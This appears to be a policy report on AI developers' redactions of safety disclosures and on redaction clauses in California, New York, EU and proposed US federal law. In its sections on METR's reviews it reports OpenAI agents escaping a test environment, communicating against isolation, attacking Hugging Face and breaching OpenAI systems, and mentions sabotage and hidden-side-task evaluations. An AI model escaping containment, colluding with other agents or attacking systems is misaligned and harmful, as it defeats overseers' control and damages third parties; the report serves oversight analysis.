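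## What AI developers have withheld on grounds of misuse

AI developers were withholding work for fear of misuse years before legislators wrote any misuse exception. They decided what to publish, and outsiders could judge those decisions only by the reasons developers gave. The law now requires some disclosure, but developers still write many of their safety reports under their own policies and choose whether to let anyone check what they leave out.

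### Two early decisions at OpenAI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing fairly convincingly. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the largest one, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had released their own copy, about the same size as the full model, after spending roughly $50,000 on computing.

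The lack of misuse could mean that the delay gave others time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. But the public knew what OpenAI was holding back, and after nine months outsiders could study the full model and judge whether the fear had been reasonable.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, design, hardware, training data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4. The report did not say which reason applied to which detail, or set a date for releasing any of them.

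Mixed reasons like these are hard to check. Suppose a critic shows that a list of the computer chips used to train GPT-4 could not help anyone commit a crime. OpenAI could answer that the list would help competitors. If the critic then shows that competitors already know which chips OpenAI uses, OpenAI could cite safety again. Readers could not tell from the report which reason mattered more. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he said it would become more important.

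### Anthropic's redactions and the reviewer who read them

Anthropic now publishes risk reports, which assess how dangerous its models are overall and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for redacting the first, a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. It removed text that would "directly increase risks related to misuse", and text whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of releasing it. On this wording, Anthropic weighs the public benefit only when it withholds commercial secrets. The 2011 statute that protects the Navy's blast maps requires officials to weigh the public benefit before withholding dangerous information as well.

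In February 2026, the misuse ground in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 still covered only text that would "directly" increase the risk. A later Anthropic report drops "directly" and covers any text that would increase the risk. The new wording could justify many more redactions, because almost any detail about a safeguard could help an attacker a little. The change may be only a minor edit for length, and there is no sign that Anthropic redacts more because of it.

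Anthropic showed the full text of both sabotage reports to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and asked it to comment on the redactions. METR (2025) found that the redactions in the pilot report were justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains its judgement of the Opus 4.6 report in more detail. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

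Anthropic attributed four of the report's five redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the safety redaction also protected operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

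METR did roughly what a judge does when reading withheld FOIA records in private, except that it could not order anything released. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) went further and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in its February 2026 Risk Report.

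The five redactions had little effect on METR's conclusions about Opus 4.6. Information that Anthropic left out without marking the omission seems to have mattered more. METR sent the company more than two dozen questions, and the private answers led METR to drop one objection and treat others as less serious. For example, Anthropic revealed that an automated check of its training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them, and that its tests of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had faults. Neither fact would help anyone misuse a model. The public knows them only because METR published them, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have included them.

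Anthropic arranged these reviews itself, and a company that picks its reviewer could pick a lenient one. Anthropic's policy is meant to prevent this. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the version introduced in February 2026, reviewers must have expertise in AI safety, an incentive to be honest and no major conflicts of interest. The policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances. Reviewers then get an unredacted or minimally redacted report and review it publicly. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), an update requires Anthropic to disclose its redactions and lets it divide the unredacted review among several reviewers. Dividing the text protects secrets better, but it could mean that no outsider sees how the hidden parts fit together.

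The Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, can also request an outside review. It had not requested one when the company published its next Risk Report in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR reviewed two sections of that report in October and November, according to its *Updates* (2026).

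Before publishing the August report, Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal messages, documents and code. The model's review, which Anthropic also published, criticized the company for redacting an entire incident that was among the most informative about how well its models are aligned. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract account, much as FOIA requires agencies to release the harmless parts of a record. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but kept the incident secret.

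This is weak evidence that the redaction was wrong, since the review took 24 minutes and came from one of the models under assessment. But the suggested remedy was sensible, and someone outside the company could test it by reading the unredacted account of the incident and trying to write a harmless summary. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) raised a different problem, that readers have to presume the company did not silently omit anything worse.

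### What OpenAI let METR publish

METR's terms with OpenAI have been stricter. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the public report, a condition that applied to no other report on METR's website at the time. Sato, a METR employee, later said the cuts to the report included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

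Companies had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. It also said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

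In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype never intended for release. OpenAI therefore had both commercial secrets and details of an attack to protect.

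METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its access to OpenAI. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

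The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI set the range of dates, and the investigation covered seven agreed questions. These excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

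OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of METR's work. The private version of the report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited METR to thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some quantities and part of one agent's name. METR says at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

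Where METR gives a reason for OpenAI's redactions, it is intellectual property rather than misuse, even though the report is about a real cyberattack. METR may have had few dangerous instructions to cut, because it concentrated on how the agents behaved and relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some of the technical details.

Readers on the forum LessWrong complained about the narrow scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite METR back. METR partly conceded the point, writing that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

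OpenAI did not use its power to suppress the most embarrassing findings. The report says that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The limits on what the investigators could ask probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. These limits are also harder for readers to notice because, unlike redactions, they leave no visible gap in the text.

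### What the marked redactions add up to

The table shows what these documents say about their omissions.

| Document | Marked or described as withheld | Reason or rule stated | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pilot sabotage report (2025) | Some passages | Misuse or commercial sensitivity | METR saw all redacted text |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 sabotage report (February 2026) | Five passages | Intellectual property (four), public safety (one) | METR saw all redacted text |
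| Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as described by The Next Web | One entire incident | General policy of protecting sensitive details | METR later reviewed two sections |
| METR on GPT-5 (2025) | Checklist details, longer reasoning extracts, some context | OpenAI had to approve the report because of sensitive information | METR wrote the report |
| METR on four developers (2026) | Non-public evidence that companies did not approve | Each company's approval | METR wrote the report |
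| METR on the Hugging Face attack (August 2026) | Some quantities, part of an agent's name, reasoning beyond 30 excerpts | Intellectual property | METR and Redwood saw the transcripts |
| The same report | Names of some outside services | Nobody had yet publicly linked them to the incident | METR and Redwood knew the names |

Only the Opus 4.6 report gives enough detail for a count, and misuse accounts for one of its five redactions. This suggests that developers do not routinely present trade secrets as dangers, at least when an outsider can read the redacted text and check the stated reason. But most of the evidence comes from companies that agreed to be checked, and five redactions are far too few to show what the rest of the industry does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes redactions mainly as a way to protect things such as training methods and the organisations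 it works with, and neither example concerns misuse.

A redaction mark can also reveal very little. In the contents list of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell from the list what the appendix is about.

Nobody can count unmarked omissions. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, design, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed, although Anthropic published a lengthy system card. A developer may mark where it deleted a sentence from a finished report, but it has nothing to mark if it never wrote the sentence. Rules that cover only redactions could therefore encourage developers to write less.

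### Has disclosure fallen?

Transparency indexes avoid part of this problem because they look for answers to a fixed list of questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company describes its training data. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) treated this 31% drop as evidence that leading developers are concealing more.

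The two averages are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, according to its home page. It also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got only 14 points each. Without those two, the average would have been about 45, still well below 58.

Data collection also changed. In 2024, every company in the index submitted a report on its own models. In 2025, seven companies did so, and the index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies can include unpublished facts in their own reports, so some of the fall may reflect less cooperation with the index rather than less information on company websites. Isolating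 a real decline would require applying the 2024 questions to the same companies' public documents in both years.

The risk of misuse explains little of what AI developers withhold. The index does not record why companies withhold information, but Wan and colleagues found them most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. Knowing a company's electricity costs or how many people use its chatbot would not help someone plan an attack. Competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits are more likely reasons for hiding most of this information, especially the sources of training data.

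The danger of publishing training methods is less clear. A full description could help someone build a capable model without safeguards, so a developer can honestly call it dangerous. But using it would also take a huge amount of computing power, which a rival company or a government is much more likely to have than a lone criminal. A developer that cites danger should therefore have to say who could use the description and how.

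IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions. But IBM is an imperfect example for frontier developers, because its systems are less capable and describing them reveals less.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how well 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release and found uneven progress. It also warned that developers increasingly share information in private, and that voluntary commitments and new laws are pushing them to do so. Private disclosure may be right for the results of weapons-related tests on a model, but it is harder to justify for a model's effects on its users, since people can't discuss or challenge evidence that only a regulator has seen.

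### How dangerous the details have become

Developers now have much better reasons for caution than OpenAI had in 2019. Anthropic reported in a system card that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had stronger overall cyber abilities than any model it had previously released. The Next Web reported that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws, found 10,000 critical ones in a month. The Hugging Face attack showed that models can break into a real company's systems.

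The biology results are less clear-cut but still worrying. Anthropic said in its August report that its models might significantly help people who want to build chemical or biological weapons. It said the models fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, which requires a model to substitute for scarce human experts. But the company had recently rewritten that threshold, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" such people. If Anthropic had not published both versions, readers could not have seen that the new standard was higher.

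These abilities justify withholding some things much more than others. An attacker could immediately use a list of questions that got past a model's safety filter, or the model's answers to them. The overall failure rate would help an attacker much less, and outsiders need it to judge whether the safeguards work. Publishing the rate can still be dangerous if it shows that one kind of attack usually works, but that danger mostly ends once the developer blocks the attack.

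An incident in the August report shows that the case for secrecy can weaken once a flaw is fixed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors and others rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Announcing the gap while it was open would have shown would-be attackers that they could avoid the filters by getting a job with one of Anthropic's suppliers. After Anthropic closed the gap, keeping it secret would mainly have protected the company's reputation.

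Anthropic published the details about four months after the gap closed, partly so that other developers would check for the same problem. It had used a model to search the exchanges, and its staff read 92 of the transcripts the model flagged. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though the search could have missed some.

The company also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because its Risk Report from that month did not cover these platforms. A reviewer who read the full, unredacted report could still have missed this gap.

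## Redaction clauses in AI disclosure laws

Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to publish some of the safety documents they used to write voluntarily, and has set rules for what they may redact. New York's version takes effect in January 2027, the European Union has its own rules, and a bill in Congress would override the state laws. They all let companies withhold dangerous details, but they differ in whether anyone outside the company can read what it removed.

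### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

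A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It must also publish a transparency report with each new model, often as part of a system card. The report summarises the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

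The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control.

Because the law requires only summaries of the assessments, a company can leave out a detail without redacting anything. Suppose a developer tests whether people can trick its model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, and one trick works in 8% of attempts. The developer could publish the failure rate, delete the description of the trick and mark the deletion. Or it could write that its safeguards worked in the great majority of tests, with no deletion to mark. The main defence against the vaguer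 version is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the vaguer version is true, and the ban exempts any statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

### The wording of the exception

A developer may make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The public safety ground most clearly serves as a misuse exception. The law does not define public safety or specify how likely or serious the harm must be. The developer also does not have to weigh the harm against the public's interest in disclosure, whereas the Department of Defense must do so before it withholds a blast map.

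The word "necessary" limits what a company can redact. If deleting one sentence would protect the public, deleting the whole page is not necessary, so the clause implies something like FOIA's duty to release the parts of a record that can be separated from the exempt material. It is also hard to call a redaction necessary if the same fact is already in a textbook. But the company applies this test to its own report, and no one is required to check the result.

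For each redaction, the company must describe the "character and justification", but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The qualification is reasonable because an explanation can reveal what was removed. If the developer in the example wrote that it had removed a trick involving a particular foreign language, an attacker would know where to start. But the qualification also lets a company cite the danger that justified a redaction as a reason to say little about it. A company could write "removed for public safety" and argue that anything more would be dangerous.

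The company must keep the redacted text for five years but does not have to show it to anyone, though the state attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The penalties apply to a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", and publishing one with unjustified redactions should count as such a failure. Smaller frontier developers must publish a more basic report, which they may also redact, but the penalty section does not cover them.

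A reader who suspects that a redaction hides something embarrassing has no right of appeal. A Californian can only complain to the state attorney general, who hasn't seen the text either, whereas a FOIA requester can ask a judge to read the record.

Employees are better placed to object. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe their company has broken the law and tell the attorney general. An evaluator who knows that a "public safety" redaction covers a poor test result could therefore report it. This may be the law's best check on redactions, because an employee doesn't have to guess what was redacted. But it depends on someone being willing to accuse their employer, and illegal retaliation can be hard to prove.

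The clause has been in force for less than a year, so the attorney general and the courts have had little time to settle what "necessary" means. Disagreements about redactions would also normally stay private unless the attorney general sued.

### How internal assessments left public view

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report emphasised transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to reflect it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A California Senate press release from Wiener's office said the bill would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field".

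Official summaries described redaction as a way to protect intellectual property, but four of the final clause's five grounds have nothing to do with a company's commercial secrets. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on redaction procedures in its outline of the August text, so the clause was not a last-minute addition.

The late changes concerned which documents the public would get. The August outline also has a section on publishing assessments of the risks from models that a company uses internally. A California Legislature analysis records that the Assembly amended the bill on 5 September, and the law that Newsom signed later that month doesn't require developers to publish these assessments. Instead, large developers must send a summary of them in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three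 months or on another reasonable schedule.

This matters more than the wording of the redaction clause, because readers of a redacted report can at least see where something is missing. Some of the most serious risks now also arise from internal use. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, came mainly from an unreleased prototype.

One argument for confidential filing is that an internal assessment may describe unreleased products and weaknesses the company has not yet fixed. A company may also be franker with an official than with the public. If the law had required publication, companies might have redacted the most useful parts, and the state would have seen no more than anyone else. But the state still gets only a summary, and journalists and independent researchers get nothing to compare it with.

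The law also exempts these summaries, reports of critical safety incidents, and employees' complaints from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such limits, and they said that publishing the documents could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. On that reasoning, the state may withhold a whole report because part of it might be dangerous. Officials do not have to redact the harmful parts and release the rest, and the exemption never expires.

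Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that officials must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity. The danger exception therefore applies even to sharing within government.

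From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office must anonymise and aggregate the information, and leave out anything that would compromise the interests listed in the redaction clause. Aggregation works well for data such as toxic emissions, which thousands of factories report, but badly for a few incidents at a few companies. If the state reviews two incidents in a year, it may be unable to describe either in useful detail without revealing which company was involved.

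The annual report may also omit important events. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's escape from a test environment might not count if nobody was hurt, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that greatly raised the risk of catastrophe. The office may also let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require them to report anything to California.

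### New York's amended law

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after she and the legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments replaced much of the original law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the result closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. This reduces the burden on companies, which can probably write one set of documents for both states. It also means California's choices about secrecy have influence outside the state.

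New York may enforce its law more actively. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul promised a new office to receive incident reports and promote transparency. A version of the amendments that BillTrack50 summarised in January would make large developers pay for the office and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A specialised office could learn to tell necessary redactions from those that merely suit the developer, which would be harder for an emergency services agency that mostly deals with fires and earthquakes.

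The two laws are similar partly because of what legislators could get passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026 with rules abroad, found that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Companies were already deciding what to redact from their voluntary reports, so a law modelled on that practice would naturally leave the decision to them.

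### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies more on regulators than on the public to read safety information. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter gives the European Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, normally without redactions.

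The code asks companies to give the public only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards, as well as sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the code does not require them to describe or justify each removal. Officials who receive the full documents must keep them confidential.

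A European regulator can therefore compare what a company published with what it left out, which no official in California can do routinely. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. But the code gives readers no procedure to challenge a removal, so the public has to trust officials to make the comparison and take the result seriously.

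The Act uses a blunter exception for government systems. It creates a public database of high-risk AI systems, but those for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The concern is that people could evade a system they knew about. For example, a smuggler who knew how border software chose which lorries to search could disguise a shipment. That is a good reason to hide how the software works, but a much weaker reason to hide that a border agency uses it.

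Digital rights groups objected that the exception hides AI systems from the people over whom the state has the most power. Asylum seekers, for example, can't choose a different border agency. The exception also depends on who uses a system and for what purpose, so nobody has to show that publishing a particular entry would do harm. Exemption 7(E) of FOIA covers similar information, but it focuses on techniques and guidelines, and a requester can challenge an agency's use of it in court.

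### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines California's emphasis on publication with Europe's emphasis on giving regulators the full text. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

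It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft already required developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits. Some in industry thought the draft went too far. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted one objection that its audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk.

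The FRONTIER Act has different redaction rules for what companies write about themselves and for what outside assessors write about them. A company could redact its own documents, which include safety frameworks and a report on each new model, to protect the interests listed in SB 53. It could also redact them to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that SB 53 lacks.

This extra ground could weaken the disclosure duty considerably. Developers have a legitimate reason to want it, since a detailed description of a filter helps people get past the filter. Anthropic lists a similar concern among its reasons for the cuts in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, saying that it does not want to tell attackers too much about its current protections. But the public reads a safety report largely to find out whether a developer's protections work. In the nerve agent example, a company might delete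 the 8% failure rate along with the trick, claiming that the rate describes a risk-prevention mechanism. The better reading is that a company may hide only information that would weaken the mechanism if published, but the bill does not say so.

Unlike SB 53, this part of the bill also does not require a redaction to be necessary. It requires only that a company make the redaction "to" protect one of the listed interests. A court could interpret that word as requiring necessity, but a company's lawyers would have more room to argue.

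In return, the company would have to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. It would also have to justify each redaction, and the bill lacks California's allowance for cases where the explanation would itself be dangerous. The Under Secretary could set standards for the justifications, which might stop companies from relying on stock phrases.

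The bill is inconsistent about auditors' reports. Large developers, which for this purpose have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years, must hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. One provision gives the Under Secretary access to the auditor's report only in redacted form. But companies must publish these reports, and the general rule on redactions requires an unredacted copy of anything a company publishes in redacted form. Unless Congress fixes this, a company could claim that the narrower provision applies.

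The rules for outside assessors are stricter. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The organisation reports at least every six months, and the developer must publish a copy within 30 days. The public version may leave out information "only to the extent reasonably necessary" to protect a listed interest. If the developer moves material to a confidential annex, the public version must describe what is missing and why.

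The bill would also require the assessor to disclose any material limits on what it could examine, as METR already did in its report on the Hugging Face attack.

Only these assessments come with a procedure for disputing redactions. The federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they think is too broad. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide and may read the full text in private. The bill does not specify what happens if the redaction fails the review. But it requires companies to publish assessments with only permitted redactions, so a company that refused to restore the text could face a lawsuit, an order to publish it and a penalty of up to $1 million a day. After 30 days the company could owe $30 million, while a similar violation in California might cost $1 million in total.

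This is still weaker than the review FOIA gives requesters. A journalist or a researcher could not start a dispute, and the Under Secretary would have the same incentives as other officials to err toward secrecy. Letting state attorneys general request reviews helps, because they may belong to a different party and have less reason to protect the Under Secretary's relationship with the industry.

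The bill also exempts the assessments and supporting material in the Under Secretary's files from FOIA. Without that exemption, a requester could ask for the full assessment and make the government defend each redaction in court. The bill has no such exemption for companies' own reports, so a requester could seek the unredacted copies. The government would probably refuse under Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, but it would have to defend the refusal in court. It is unclear whether the sponsors intended this difference.

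Like California, the federal government would receive incident reports in confidence and produce an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2028. The federal summary would cover more incidents because the federal definition is broader, including any loss of control or theft of a frontier model, whether or not anybody gets hurt.

### How the rules compare

The table sets these rules beside FOIA. The two columns for the FRONTIER Act describe a bill, and the others describe rules in force.

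| | FOIA | SB 53 | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act: companies' own reports | FRONTIER Act: outside assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Nine exemptions, a few based on danger | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | As in SB 53, plus risk-prevention mechanisms | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, privacy |
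| Standard of harm | Reasonably foreseeable harm, or another law forbids release | Redaction is "necessary" | Publication would undermine safeguards or expose commercial information | Redaction is meant to protect a listed interest | Redaction is "reasonably necessary" |
| Who decides first | Agency | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Reasons required | Exemption normally marked at each cut | Character and justification, as far as secrecy permits | None for each removal | Character and justification | Character and justification, including for omitted material |
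| Who sees the full text | Agency, and a judge if there is a lawsuit | Company, which keeps it for five years | AI Office, in most cases | Under Secretary | Assessor, Under Secretary and federal attorney general |
| Appeal | Agency, then a court | None for readers | None for readers | None for readers | Officials can ask the Under Secretary for a review |
| Expiry | Only for some records, such as classified ones | None | None | None | None |
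| Penalty | Legal costs, and in rare cases discipline | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |

None of the AI rules sets an expiry date for redactions, so the developer in the example could keep the trick secret even after blocking it. SB 53 does have a five-year limit, but once it passes, a company may destroy the hidden text without ever having published it.

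The FRONTIER Act sets an end point for one kind of delay. A company that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons can postpone the public report until it releases the model more openly, provided it gives the report to the Under Secretary immediately. But if the model stays with a few confidential customers, such as intelligence agencies, the public might never see the report.

FOIA also differs from the other rules because it covers the secrets of government agencies rather than those of companies. An agency is supposed to serve the public that requests its records, while a company has competitors, shareholders and no general duty to tell the public how its products work. This helps explain why legislators gave companies more discretion. But it is also a reason to check companies' redactions more closely, because companies have more to gain from unjustified ones than most agencies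 do.

### The leaked Anthropic draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, tell the public what they found and submit to independent evaluation, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

The draft followed policy proposals that Anthropic had released in June. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) called for a public summary of test results, a safety framework, a system card for each major release and regular risk reports. A companion post, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that companies describe their security measures to the public in general terms and give an agency the details on request. Anthropic also wanted at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of each developer's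 tests and risk reports.

Critics focused on who those evaluators would be. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reported that the draft let evaluators certify themselves and did not let the Commerce Department set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". An outsider who reads the full text is a useful check on redactions only if they are willing to object. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an assessor needs a licence, must prove its independence from the industry and can lose the licence for inadequate work.

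Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft had gone to a small number of congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a bill a company circulates shows what it is asking for, and that these terms were a bad sign even as a starting point. Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its rules on company security. Cimino conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, then reported on 20 October that Anthropic had said it would revise the draft.

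The Anthropic draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act. Californians would lose the rule that a redaction in a company's own report must be necessary. In exchange, the Under Secretary, a federal official, would receive the full text, and the largest companies would have to publish outside assessments under a stricter rule. That could be a good trade if the Under Secretary read the redacted passages and challenged bad ones, but readers would have no way to make the Under Secretary do so.

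The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They could then clarify what the Under Secretary may see and define "risk-prevention mechanisms".

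## How to write a misuse exception that stays narrow

The AI disclosure rules all let the company decide first what is too dangerous to publish. That will probably not change, because only the company has the full report when it makes that decision. But legislators can choose how strong the company's reasons must be, who checks them and what happens if they are wrong. Their most important choice is the standard of harm, and FOIA has had one since 2016.

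### The foreseeable-harm test

Suppose an official wrote a memo in 2012 advising against an office move. The move went ahead and the official has retired. The memo still falls under Exemption 5, which protects internal advice so that officials can be frank. Before 2016, the statute let the agency withhold the memo on that basis alone. Under the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, the agency must also reasonably foresee that its release would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids release. The Department of Justice's *OIP Summary of the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016* notes that the Act wrote the department's own earlier policy into law. Congress thought agencies were overusing exemptions, especially the one for internal advice.

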